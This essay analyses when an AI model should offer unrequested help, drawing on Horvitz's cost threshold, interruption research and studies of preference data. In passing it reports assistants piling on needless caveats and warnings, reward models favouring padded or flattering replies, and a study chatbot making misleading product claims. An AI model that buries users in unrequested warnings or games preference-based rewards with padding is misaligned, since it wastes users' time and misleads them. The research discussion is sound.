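Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. Just before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such a notice makes people harder to persuade. They had 1,500 adults in the UK discuss a policy issue with a chatbot that was arguing for one side. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but they saw different notices:

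| Notice | Average shift toward the chatbot's side (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying it as AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus its goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label made no meaningful difference. Nearly 98 percent of those who saw it remembered it, but people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot: 98 to 99 percent of every group said so, including the group with no label. The longer notice gave people new information by disclosing that the chatbot was trying to change their mind and had instructions to hide this.

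The longer notice halved the effect, but this doesn't prove that people reached better conclusions. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, so some people may have dismissed good arguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also can't tell which part of the notice mattered, and they warn that the notice may become less effective as people get used to it.

New information seems to matter more than detail. Many drug alerts name the drug and the risk, but doctors still override them because they already know that the patient tolerates the drug. Similarly, a warning that an attacker could tamper with the customer database may change what the programmer does the first time she reads it. If she replies that the shop is a test copy with no real customers, the assistant has no reason to repeat the warning unless she later asks how to put the shop online.

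## When is an interjection worth its cost?

An assistant can rarely be sure that the programmer needs a warning, so it has to weigh the chance that she does against what she loses by being interrupted if she doesn't. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) turned this trade-off into a simple rule.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

Horvitz illustrated the rule with LookOut, a program that read each email as its user opened it and estimated how likely she was to want to schedule a meeting. It could open her calendar and fill in an appointment, or do nothing. An assistant deciding whether to speak faces the same four possible outcomes:

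| | The user needs help | The user doesn't need help |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant speaks** | Useful interjection | False alarm |
| **The assistant stays silent** | Missed chance to help | Undisturbed work |

Horvitz assigned a value to each outcome, but only the differences within each column affect the decision. Let *B* be what the user gains if the assistant speaks when she needs help, and *L* what she loses if it speaks when she doesn't. If *p* is the probability that she needs help, speaking is worth this much more than silence on average:

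*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, so the assistant should speak when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

Suppose a useful tip saves the programmer 5 minutes and a needless one wastes 1 minute of her time. The threshold probability that a tip is useful is then 1/6, or about 17 percent, so the assistant should sometimes speak even when its tip is probably needless. If it offers five tips that each have a 20 percent chance of being useful, it can expect to save her 5 minutes once and waste 1 minute four times, for a net gain of 1 minute.

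The threshold depends on the user's situation. It rises to 50 percent if she is concentrating so deeply that she loses 5 minutes to a needless tip. Horvitz notes that it falls when she is in a hurry, because missing out on help then hurts her more, and when she has a large screen, because an unwanted calendar is less likely to cover her work.

LookOut could also ask whether the user wanted help, which creates a second threshold. Suppose an agent notices a bug. Fixing it without asking saves the programmer 5 minutes if she wants the fix, but takes her 4 minutes to undo if she doesn't. Asking first saves her 4 minutes if she wants the fix and wastes half a minute if she doesn't. Asking is then better than silence once the chance that she wants the fix exceeds 11 percent, but fixing the bug without asking is better than asking only above 78 percent.

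### Why rare needs cause many false alarms

Suppose the assistant could speak at 100 moments during a morning, and the programmer needs help at five of them. Its detector catches 80 percent of these needs and mistakenly reports a need at 10 percent of the other 95 moments. On average, this produces four useful interjections and 9.5 false alarms.

| Cost of a false alarm | Saved by useful interjections | Lost to false alarms | Net result |
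|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 min | 9.5 min | 10.5 min gained |
| 2.5 minutes | 20 min | 23.75 min | 3.75 min lost |

The threshold gives the same answers. When the detector reports a need, the need is real about 30 percent of the time (4 in 13.5). That is above the 17 percent threshold when a false alarm wastes 1 minute, but below the 33 percent threshold when it wastes 2.5. If the programmer needed help at 20 of the 100 moments, the same detector would produce 16 useful interjections and 8 false alarms, and save her an hour overall even if each false alarm wasted 2.5 minutes.

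Real detectors may miss more needs than the one in this example. *GUIDE* (2026) tested whether AI models can tell when people using software need help, and all but one of the models detected fewer than 37 percent of the needs. If the detector in the example detected 37 percent, it would produce a small loss even if each false alarm took 1 minute, though a detector that reports fewer needs may also raise fewer false alarms. Every model did better when it was told what the user was doing, such as exploring or struggling. The models in *GUIDE* included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best. On a newer test, *HALO* (2026), the best proprietary model reached 73 percent acceptability.

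Step-by-step reasoning can lead a model to offer help that isn't needed. *ProAgentBench* (2026) describes a model that correctly classified someone browsing the web as needing no help. When told to reason step by step, it cited a page about Google Gemini as a sign that the person might be doing research, and concluded that they might need assistance.

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, apply a version of Horvitz's rule to a current language model. They separate the probability that a user needs help from the probability that she will accept the offer, and have the assistant speak when

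probability of acceptance ≥ *C*<sub>FA</sub> / (*C*<sub>FA</sub> + probability of need × *C*<sub>FN</sub>)

where *C*<sub>FA</sub> is the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of missed help. With costs of 1 and 5 minutes, an assistant that is certain of the need should speak if the chance of acceptance is at least 17 percent. If the chance of need is only 10 percent, the chance of acceptance has to be at least 67 percent.

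In the paper's test, 23 percent of PRISM's proposals were false alarms, compared with 50 percent for an earlier system. But the paper's figures for accuracy, missed needs and false alarms imply that PRISM made a proposal in 231 of the 233 test cases. Its lower false-alarm rate therefore seems to come mainly from better proposals, and is little evidence that it stays silent when it should.

Fu and colleagues also found that the rule can work poorly if the probabilities are wrong. Before they trained the model to estimate probabilities, a threshold based on costs alone caught only 39 percent of needs, while a fixed 50 percent cutoff caught 92 percent with fewer false alarms. A developer therefore needs to check that users need help in about 30 percent of the cases where the model estimates a 30 percent chance of need.

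### Estimating what a false alarm costs

For code completion, researchers can measure how many seconds a suggestion takes up. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) proposes hiding a suggestion if the programmer would probably take longer to check and edit it than to write the code herself. Timing only the check before acceptance can underestimate the total, because programmers sometimes check the suggestion again afterward. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), programmers who stopped to check a suggestion before accepting it took about 4 seconds on average, or 7 seconds with later checks included.

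Minutes and seconds leave out annoyance. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), instead asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid an interruption. People gave separate prices for different kinds of interruption, such as a phone call or a silent alert, and for different states, such as deep concentration. Software then estimated how likely the person was to be in each state:

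expected cost = sum over all states of (probability of the state × price in that state)

For example, one user of a later system priced an alert at $1 when busy and nothing when free. If the software estimates a 70 percent chance that this person is busy, the expected cost of an alert is 70 cents.

Horvitz and Apacible filmed office workers for five hours each to train software to estimate the cost of interrupting them. The workers then watched the recordings and labeled each period as a low, medium or high cost time to interrupt. The software used computer activity, calendars, sound and head position to identify the level, and it was right 73 percent of the time for one worker and 64 percent for another. Always guessing the most common level would have been right 53 percent of the time for the first worker and 37 percent for the second.

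These results probably overstate how well the software would do on a new day. The researchers cut the recordings into two-second slices and chose the test slices at random, so most had nearly identical neighbors in the training data. When they trained the software on one worker and tested it on the other, its accuracy was only 28 and 32 percent, so a developer can't assume that one person's signs of being busy apply to someone else.

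In *BusyBody* (2004), Horvitz, Koch and Apacible collected labels during the working day, using pop-ups with a sound alert to ask people whether they were busy. The resulting models were right 70 to 87 percent of the time for four people. The pop-ups were themselves interruptions, and these people found them somewhat annoying.

Stated prices have other weaknesses. Nobody paid, so people had little reason to think hard about the amount. They may also fail to notice some of the time they lose, and a wealthy user may name a higher price than a poor user for the same disruption.

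People may also want alerts that they know disrupt them. In *Notifications and Awareness* (2010), Iqbal and Horvitz had 20 Microsoft employees turn off email notifications for a week. Twelve opened their email program about 41 percent less often, but the other eight opened it more than twice as often, apparently to check for messages they might be missing. Of the 18 who answered a survey afterward, 17 wanted the notifications back. Iqbal and Horvitz recruited only people whose notifications were already on, the default setting, so other people might feel differently. But for some users, an assistant's silence can also disrupt work, because they interrupt themselves to check whether it has found anything.

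### Waiting until a deadline

Horvitz's rule compares speaking now with not speaking, but the assistant can also speak later. Waiting for a breakpoint can make an interjection less disruptive, but the information may become less useful. Under *bounded deferral*, the assistant waits until the user is free or until a deadline, whichever comes first.

Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, work out the best deadline. If the user becomes free before it, she loses only what the delay cost her. If she is still busy at the deadline, she pays for both the delay and the interruption. The assistant should therefore keep waiting as long as

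chance per second that she becomes free × cost of interrupting her > value lost per second of delay

Suppose the programmer has a 1-in-50 chance of becoming free each second, and interrupting her while she is busy delays her work by 150 seconds. Each second of waiting then saves her 3 seconds on average, so the assistant should wait to give her a tip about her code, which will be almost as useful a minute later. But if she is about to run a command that deletes her customer table, the warning will be useless in ten seconds, and the assistant should speak before then even if she is busy.

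The figures in this example are fairly realistic. Achloptas and Horvitz analyzed 4,803 busy spells among 113 Microsoft employees and found that they lasted 43 seconds on average. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) treats spell lengths as an upper limit on messages' waiting times, because a message can arrive partway through a spell. However, messages are more likely to arrive during long spells than short ones. The average and spread of the spell lengths imply an average wait of about 53 seconds, which is still short.

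Horvitz and colleagues also matched a week of two employees' email against records of when they were busy. They calculated that a four-minute deadline would have cut the alerts that reached the employees while busy from 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to none for the other, but nobody experienced the delays. The employees had defined "busy" by simple rules, such as which program they were using, so someone who switched from a code editor to a browser might count as free while still thinking about the same bug.

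Deferring interjections can still change the result for the 100 moments in the earlier example. Suppose waiting cuts the time lost to each false alarm from 2.5 minutes to 1 minute, but also cuts the time saved by each useful interjection by half a minute. The programmer then gains 18 minutes and loses 9.5, for a net gain of 8.5 minutes instead of a net loss of 3.75.

### What users don't know to ask

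Some of the most valuable interjections are ones the user could not have requested, like the warning about the hole in the programmer's database code. In *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2025) argue that an assistant which only answers questions limits people to what they can put into words. OpenAI made a similar argument when it introduced ChatGPT Pulse.

An assistant can infer less from a user's silence when the user doesn't know a problem exists. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a programmer needs help with syntax, and that she would ask for it 80 percent of the time if she needed it. If she hasn't asked, the chance that she needs it falls to about 8 percent. But if there is a 30 percent chance that her code contains a flaw she has never heard of, the chance stays at 30 percent, because she wouldn't ask about it. Even for problems a user could ask about, silence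 can be weak evidence that she doesn't need help. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) cites research showing that students often fail to seek help they need.

Kaur and colleagues warn that unrequested ideas can overwhelm or mislead people, and argue that an assistant should do less when it understands the situation poorly or when its action would be hard to reverse. They draw on management research that describes an employee's role as a core of fixed duties surrounded by a zone where initiative is welcome because others can correct any mistakes. Initiative beyond that zone is overreach. By this standard, the assistant may tell the programmer about the hole, but it shouldn't rewrite her live database without permission.

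Kaur and colleagues also object that rules like Horvitz's assume that the assistant already understands the task and what matters to the user. This objection is weaker when the assistant knows about a problem the user has missed. The assistant knows about the hole in the programmer's code, so it can estimate how likely the hole is to matter and apply the rule. The objection is stronger when neither of them has thought of the problem, because the assistant then has no probability to use, though it also has nothing specific to say. Kaur and colleagues hope that future assistants will ask questions that reveal such gaps, but their paper argues for this without testing whether assistants can do it.

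### When the harm is severe

*B* is very large when an interjection prevents severe or irreversible harm. If losing her customer records would mean 40 hours of extra work for the programmer, a warning that prevents the loss saves her 2,400 minutes. If a false alarm takes 1 minute of her time, the assistant should warn her whenever the chance that she needs the warning is above about 1 in 2,400.

Applied literally, this would justify a warning about almost any line of code that touches the database, but she would soon stop reading the warnings, as doctors do with drug alerts. If she reads only one in 20, each is worth 120 minutes on average instead of 2,400, and the threshold rises to about 1 in 120. A developer therefore has to consider how many other warnings the user will see when setting the threshold for one.

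An assistant can often avoid this problem by waiting until the danger is more likely. A warning is much more likely to matter when the programmer is about to delete the table than when she opens the file. An automatic backup may be better still, because it makes the mistake reversible without interrupting her.

Some researchers would set firm limits on severe harm rather than rely on average costs and benefits. Fu and colleagues want firm safety rules so that their system can't suppress a critical security warning. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes first excluding any option, potentially including silence, whose chance of severe loss exceeds a set limit. This avoids having to assign a numerical value to a disaster, but someone still has to choose the limit, and the method works only if the assistant can estimate very small probabilities.

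### Values that nobody knows

In the example with 100 moments, the assistant is helpful if a false alarm wastes 1 minute and harmful if it wastes 2.5. Few developers could say which figure is closer for their users. *PASK* (2026) defines an assistant's goal as the value of its help minus the weighted cost of its interruptions. A lower weight favors speaking more often, so a developer who benefits from frequent use could choose a low one.

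The right values for missed help and false alarms also change during a task. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed values don't account for this. Missed help does more harm as a deadline approaches, while a false alarm matters less when the user is visibly stuck.

Observing users doesn't fully solve the problem, because an assistant that stays silent usually can't find out whether it should have spoken. Tang and colleagues warn that an assistant trained on acceptances may learn to make offers to people who readily accept them and to overlook others who would benefit. If an assistant never mentions the security hole in the database code, its records won't show the missed opportunity unless an attack later exposes the hole.

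LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds, but it is hard to choose a threshold without seeing its effects. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani built a more practical control for email alerts, which showed how many interruptions per hour to expect from each setting. An assistant could do the same, since most people can judge whether they would tolerate four suggestions an hour.

Rough estimates are enough for some decisions. A tip about variable names that might save the programmer ten seconds isn't worth interrupting her debugging, whether the interruption delays her by one minute or three.

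### Costs that add up

The rule is applied to each interjection separately, so interjections that all pass can be worse together than they are individually. Suppose a reply could include any of 30 caveats, each of which takes 5 seconds to read and has a 2 percent chance of saving the programmer 5 minutes. The threshold is 1.6 percent, so every caveat passes. Together they take two and a half minutes to read, and she has to find her two-line fix among them. The rule omits this search time because no single caveat causes it.

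False alarms can also become more disruptive as they accumulate. If the first wastes 1 minute and each later one wastes 15 seconds more than the one before, 9.5 of them waste nearly 20 minutes, almost all the time the four useful interjections save. Mehrotra and Musolesi (2017), in *Intelligent Notification Systems*, note that repeated badly timed notifications may lead people to uninstall an app. The user then also loses the useful messages, a loss that no estimate for a single message includes.

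Tang and colleagues therefore add a limit on total interruption over time. If an assistant can interject only three times an hour, it has to compare each interjection with what it might need to say later, so it should usually withhold a tip that only narrowly passes Horvitz's test. The assistant could still use up its limit on trivial tips just before something serious happens, which is a good reason to exempt warnings of severe harm.

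An assistant can still give useful help when it is limited in how much it can speak. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), 114 people had to catch problems under time pressure. Some had an assistant that planned which alerts to give within a limit on how much it could speak. They caught problems sooner and were better at telling real problems from spurious ones, and they didn't do this simply by responding to everything.

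### Goals that users would revise

Horvitz's rule takes the user's goal as given, but users' goals can change when they have time to think. At 11:40, the programmer wants her checkout working by noon and would dismiss a warning about database security. A week later, she might wish the assistant had insisted. The warning is a false alarm only if it is judged by what she wants at 11:40 rather than by what she would want on reflection.

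Tang and colleagues include long-term benefits in their calculation, but only those the user endorses. The restriction is sensible because otherwise an assistant could justify almost any interjection as being for the user's own good. But it is hard to apply in the moment because the assistant has to guess what the user would endorse.

An assistant also shouldn't assume that people who think about what they want will always choose productivity. One participant in Iqbal and Horvitz's study knew they were more productive without email notifications, but planned to keep them because they liked staying up to date. An assistant that hid the notifications to protect this person's concentration would serve a goal the person had considered and rejected.

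When the stakes allow it, an assistant can ask about the user's goal once instead of guessing every time. After the checkout is working, it could ask the programmer whether she wants security warnings as she works or in a list at the end of the day. The question takes her a few seconds at a natural break, and once she answers, later warnings are ones she has requested.

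## Why do user ratings and preference data miss the cost?

To apply Horvitz's rule, a developer needs to know how much a needless interjection disrupts the user's work. Developers usually have much more data on which replies people like, such as comparisons between replies, thumbs up or down, and counts of accepted suggestions. These data show little about how much time a user loses afterward.

### How a comparison becomes a reward

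The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as a fallback for questions with no right answer, such as which of two explanations is clearer. A reward model turns judges' choices between replies into scores, and developers train the assistant to write replies that score higher.

The scores often come from the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. As Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, explain, it turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

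probability that a judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Here *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. Each reply gets a single score, which has to cover accuracy, tone, length and anything else that influenced the judge.

Suppose the programmer asks how to stop the crash caused by a blank phone number. Reply A gives a two-line fix. Reply B gives the same fix, then suggests renaming a variable, logging failed orders, and writing some tests. Of 100 judges, 65 prefer B, perhaps because it looks more thorough. The reward model fits this result by scoring B ln(65/35), or about 0.62, points higher than A.

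The programmer's own session might go like this:

| | With reply A | With reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reply | 20 s | 1 min |
| Applying and testing the fix | 2 min | 2 min |
| Setting up the log of failed orders | – | 6 min |
| Total | 2 min 20 s | 9 min |

Reply B wins the comparison, but the session takes nearly four times as long. The judges could still be right, because the log might save her an hour next month. But none of them had a shop to run, so they would have split 65 to 35 whether or not the log turned out to be useful.

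### What the judges don't experience

Even people who are doing the task themselves can favor the less helpful assistant. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to solve as many coding problems as they could. Each programmer worked with one of seven models or with none. Models with better scores on standard coding tests generally saved programmers more time. But how often programmers accepted or copied a model's code was related to how helpful they thought it was, not reliably to how well they did. Companies may still be tempted to judge a model by acceptance because it is easier to record than the time a task takes.

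*Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports a similar gap in people's choices between AI partners. Objective measures correctly predicted 62 percent of the choices, while people's subjective ratings predicted 81 to 84 percent. Preferences can also be biased against useful help. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), people who labeled videos performed better with AI recommendations, but after trying both methods they preferred to work by hand. The paper suggests that the AI held some weaker performers to a higher standard than they would have chosen.

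Judges also tend to see too little of a session. Mozannar and colleagues note that developers generally collect preferences after a single reply or suggestion. If every reply contains three suggestions, a programmer who makes 20 requests in an afternoon receives 60, while each judge reads three. A judge may find a warning about the customer database informative, but the programmer may be seeing it for the fifteenth time and learning to skip warnings.

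People also usually give ratings before they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with two shopping chatbots, training one on judgments made right after a conversation and the other on judgments made after a simulated outcome. An AI model made these judgments during training.

Then 200 people each used one of the two chatbots. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

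| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A decision was worth −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought a suitable product cheaply. The first ratings were almost identical, even though one chatbot led to much worse purchases. The study doesn't measure the harm done by interjections, because the worse purchases resulted from misleading claims about products rather than unrequested advice. Ratings given before the outcome is known could just as easily miss an interjection's benefit, such as that of a security warning.

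### Why the data contain no silence

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so a cost that both replies share cancels out. Suppose both replies end with an offer of more help, and reading and considering the offer costs the user *c*. If the replies are otherwise worth *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub>, the difference is

(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *c*) − (*u*<sub>B</sub> − *c*) = *u*<sub>A</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub>

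When both replies make the same offer, the comparison between them comes out the same whether the offer takes none of the user's time or ten minutes. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a dataset can measure a preference only for features that differ between the replies.

A standard preference dataset consists of requests, candidate replies and choices between those replies. It doesn't cover times when users are working and have asked for nothing, such as when a programmer is tracing a bug, so it doesn't compare sending a message with sending none. It can therefore help an assistant choose between two pop-ups, but not decide whether to show one.

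Even when the data let judges compare the right kinds of replies, they may misjudge them. Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic researchers published in 2022, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised a reply's chance of being preferred by 7 percentage points. They warn that a model trained on this data may learn to avoid expressing uncertainty. Judges have to read the clarifying question, but a wrong guess by the assistant doesn't affect them. Preference data may therefore underrate check-ins and overrate extra advice.

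### The preference for longer replies

*Length bias* is a tendency to prefer longer replies even when they are no better. It matters here because most interjections lengthen a reply.

Both people and model judges tend to favor longer replies. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of speech assistants, measured a length bias of 12.9 percent in people and 17.3 percent in model judges, even though listeners can't skim a spoken reply. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that when people rated two replies as equally good but a model judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer one 68.7 percent of the time, ranging from 53.6 percent in Yoruba to 79.4 percent in Spanish.

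The bias varies a lot between judges. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favored longer replies by 11.3 percentage points more than people did, while Phi-4-mini favored them by 2 points less. People often strongly preferred longer replies. They chose the longer reply 85.6 percent of the time when judging relevance in Hindi. Some of this preference may be justified, since a longer reply can cover something a shorter one leaves out.

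Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite answers in a wordier form while trying to keep everything else the same. Preference models scored the wordier version higher 60.1 percent of the time, and scored answers rewritten as lists higher 89.5 percent of the time. Across five features, including jargon and flattery, the models' preferences differed from those of the majority of human judges in 39.4 percent of comparisons.

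The rewriting wasn't perfect. In the paper's example, the wordier answer about exercise adds that people should do at least 30 minutes a day, which some readers would want to know. Reward models' preference for lists also matched people's fairly closely, so a developer can't attribute that preference to a flaw in the models.

Researchers correct for length in several ways:

- **Retraining the reward model.** Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the padded or otherwise exaggerated reply was marked as the loser. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.
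- **Adjusting the analysis.** Movva and colleagues included the difference in word count in their calculations, so that they could estimate the effect of other features at equal length.
- **Selecting similar pairs.** *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) kept only pairs with a length ratio of at most 2 when testing for biases other than length.

These corrections help with padding, but length is a poor measure of how much an interjection disrupts the user's task. "Would you like me to write tests for the whole file?" adds only 11 words, but it can start a second task. A length penalty would barely affect that offer, but it would heavily penalize a long, necessary explanation of the fix.

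Preference data can show a dislike of unrequested extras. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare replies from different models, Movva and colleagues found that creative writing delivered without disclaimers or commentary was about 5 points more likely to win at equal length, while headings, lists and bold type added 19 points. But only seven of the 22 features they examined there were reliably linked to people's choices, so the 5-point effect could be noise.

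### Do people know when they want help?

A developer could skip the comparisons and ask users when they want an assistant to step in. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how well people can answer that question. The researchers wrote 16 email scenarios covering every combination of four factors: urgent or not, hard or easy to write, important or less important sender, and routine or novel request. Fifty people who handle email at work chose, from each of 15 pairs, the scenario where they would rather have AI draft the reply. Afterward, they ranked the four factors by importance.

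The researchers scored the 16 emails by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the 750 choices. Effort was the only factor reliably linked to the scores, with a correlation of 0.597, while the correlation for urgency was about zero. Yet people ranked urgency as the most important factor. They mentioned urgency in 66 percent of their comments at the end, compared with 20 percent of the reasons they gave while choosing.

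Lai and colleagues then compared three simple rules for predicting each choice:

| Weights based on | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type of request | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal importance | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| People's choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

A rule based on what people said predicted choices slightly worse than one that weighted every factor equally. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong, because effort came a close second in the rankings, with an average rank of 2.18 compared with 2.06 for urgency. The best rule had an advantage because its weights came from the choices it was predicting, but it was still wrong almost two times in five.

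The "behavior" in this study was also a choice between imagined emails, and nobody received a draft. The results show that people are poor at explaining their choices, but not that those choices identify when help would be useful.

### The speedup illusion

People may also misjudge how much time an assistant saves. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 401 people predicted how long simple tasks would take with and without AI. Another 836 did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o. The 24 tasks included naming Olympic medalists, summarizing an article and finding spelling mistakes.

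People's predictions of how long the tasks would take them alone were accurate on average. With AI, the tasks took 58 seconds longer than people had predicted. Yu and colleagues call this mismatch the *speedup illusion*. AI made the harder tasks about 26 seconds faster but didn't reliably speed up the easy ones.

One task shows how a wordy reply can make AI slower to use than people expect. Participants had to construct a logical argument about a pot of water on a stove, and GPT-4o tended to answer with symbols and technical terms. People predicted that AI would save them more than two minutes, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer than those who worked alone. One participant complained that the answer was "getting a bit abstruse" and asked for a simpler version.

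The team's larger paper, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), reports three experiments with 2,691 people in total. In one, people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5 seconds, a difference that was not statistically reliable. On the easy tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds and reading the reply took 38, so interjections can explain only part of the lost time.

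Both papers compare one group's predictions with another group's results, so they don't test whether people misremember a session they have just finished. But experience didn't seem to correct the illusion. People who had just done two tasks with AI were less likely than others to agree that the next tasks would be quicker alone.

Yu and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which AI assistance made professional developers 19 percent slower, although they had expected it to make them faster. Today's coding agents are much more capable, so that figure is out of date. But a developer who wants to know whether an assistant saves time still needs to measure it, because users' expectations are unreliable.

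### Acceptance and engagement

Lai and colleagues recommend learning from what users do, such as which suggestions they accept or override. This avoids relying on users' explanations, but acceptance counts leave out the time they spend on suggestions they reject.

Suppose an accepted suggestion saves the programmer 10 seconds and a rejected one wastes 4. A developer compares two versions of the same tool:

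| | Frequent suggestions | Occasional suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 100 | 20 |
| Accepted | 30 | 10 |
| Time saved by accepted suggestions | 300 s | 100 s |
| Time lost to rejected suggestions | 280 s | 40 s |
| Net time saved | 20 s | 60 s |

The frequent version gets three times as many acceptances but saves a third as much time. Here the better version has the higher acceptance *rate*, at 50 percent compared with 30. But the rate doesn't include how long each rejection takes. If the occasional suggestions were long and took 12 seconds each to reject, that version would waste 20 seconds overall with the same 50 percent acceptance rate.

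Engagement counts, such as messages sent or minutes spent in an app, can mislead even more because they rise when a task takes longer. The participant who asked for a simpler explanation of the logic problem sent an extra message because the first reply had failed. In the earlier example, reply B kept the programmer busy for 9 minutes instead of 2 minutes and 20 seconds, which would look like an improvement if measured by time in the app. The proactive mentor in the Munich experiment more than tripled learners' messages without measurably improving their learning.

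People also return to tools that don't save them time. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, participants used AI on 38 percent of easy tasks, but a separate group asked about the same tasks preferred it for only 20 percent. After being assigned to use AI on two tasks, people chose it for 44.5 percent of later easy tasks, while people who had started alone chose it for 27.7 percent. Repeat use can therefore reflect habit as well as benefit.

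### What a stopwatch misses

Ratings do capture benefits that completion time doesn't. In the first speedup study, AI reduced the effort people reported by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, even though it didn't save time overall. The car assistant that gave progress updates was no faster than the silent one, but people found it less frustrating and trusted it more.

Tone matters for similar reasons. If the programmer is worried that she has lost customer orders, a sentence explaining that the crash didn't delete anything may be worth the ten seconds it takes to read. She is the best judge of whether it reassured her, so a rating is a reasonable way to find out.

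Ratings can also reflect consequences if people give them late enough. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, satisfaction with the misleading chatbot fell by more than a point once people learned what they had bought. But even a late rating can't reflect a loss the user never notices, such as the time a shorter reply would have saved her.

Some users want the extras. A programmer who is learning the trade may welcome all three suggestions in reply B, while an expert fixing a live shop may want none. Movva and colleagues found similar variation in formatting preferences. Most of the judges in one dataset preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. A reward model that gives each reply one score for everybody can't satisfy both groups. If 65 of 100 judges prefer the reply with suggestions, training pushes the assistant to add them for the other 35 too.

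## How could evaluation and training count the cost?

Ratings and comparisons leave out what happens to the user's work afterward, so a developer who wants to measure how much an interjection disrupts that work needs another method. Researchers have tried scoring whole sessions, scoring single moments, and penalizing user effort during training. With any of these methods, an assistant can improve its score by keeping quiet, even about the hole in the programmer's customer database, if the score penalizes every interjection but gives no credit for preventing harm.

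### Scoring whole sessions

Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, score a session by the quality of its result and by how much the user and the assistant wrote along the way:

cost = user's tokens + 0.5 × assistant's tokens

productivity = *z*(quality) − *z*(cost)

A token is a word or part of a word. The assistant's tokens count half because people read faster than they write. The *z* of a number is how many standard deviations it lies above the average for the same task. A session scores 1.5 if its result is one standard deviation better than average and its cost is half a standard deviation below average.

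The researchers applied this to 184 sessions in which people worked with GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash to plan a trip, analyze a table or summarize related research. They added 42 sessions in which people used GPT-5.1 to test an idea about a dataset and draw a chart. They used a language model to score the quality of the results, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human judges.

Among the best travel plans, the cost ranged from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a 71-fold difference. Some of this may reflect more complicated trips rather than wasted effort. Whether longer sessions went with better results depended on the task:

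| Task | Correlation between quality and cost |
|---|---|
| Summarizing related research | +0.55 |
| Planning a trip | +0.27 |
| Analyzing a table | −0.13 |
| Making a chart | −0.48 |

A flat penalty for session length would therefore lower the score for useful work on a research summary. Comparing sessions only with others on the same task helps, but the formula still deducts points for exchanges that improved the summary.

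The results also give a reason not to rely on user ratings. Among sessions of similar quality, overall satisfaction was the only one of six ratings that was reliably lower when the cost was higher. In the chart task, people felt more confident in their result after a session with a higher cost.

Imai and colleagues also conclude that assistants should ask questions early. In the quarter of sessions with the highest productivity scores, the assistant asked a probing question in 44 percent of its turns, compared with 27 percent in the lowest quarter. In the first 30 percent of a session, the figures were 48 and 31 percent. Users in the productive sessions also corrected misunderstandings less often, 0.22 times per session compared with 0.83.

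This is weaker evidence for early questions than it looks. The assistant asked the same number of questions per session in both groups, 1.81 on average, but the productive sessions had fewer turns. The score favors short sessions by design, so the same number of questions makes up a larger share of the turns in high-scoring sessions. The researchers acknowledge that their findings are correlational and suggest testing whether early questions improve productivity.

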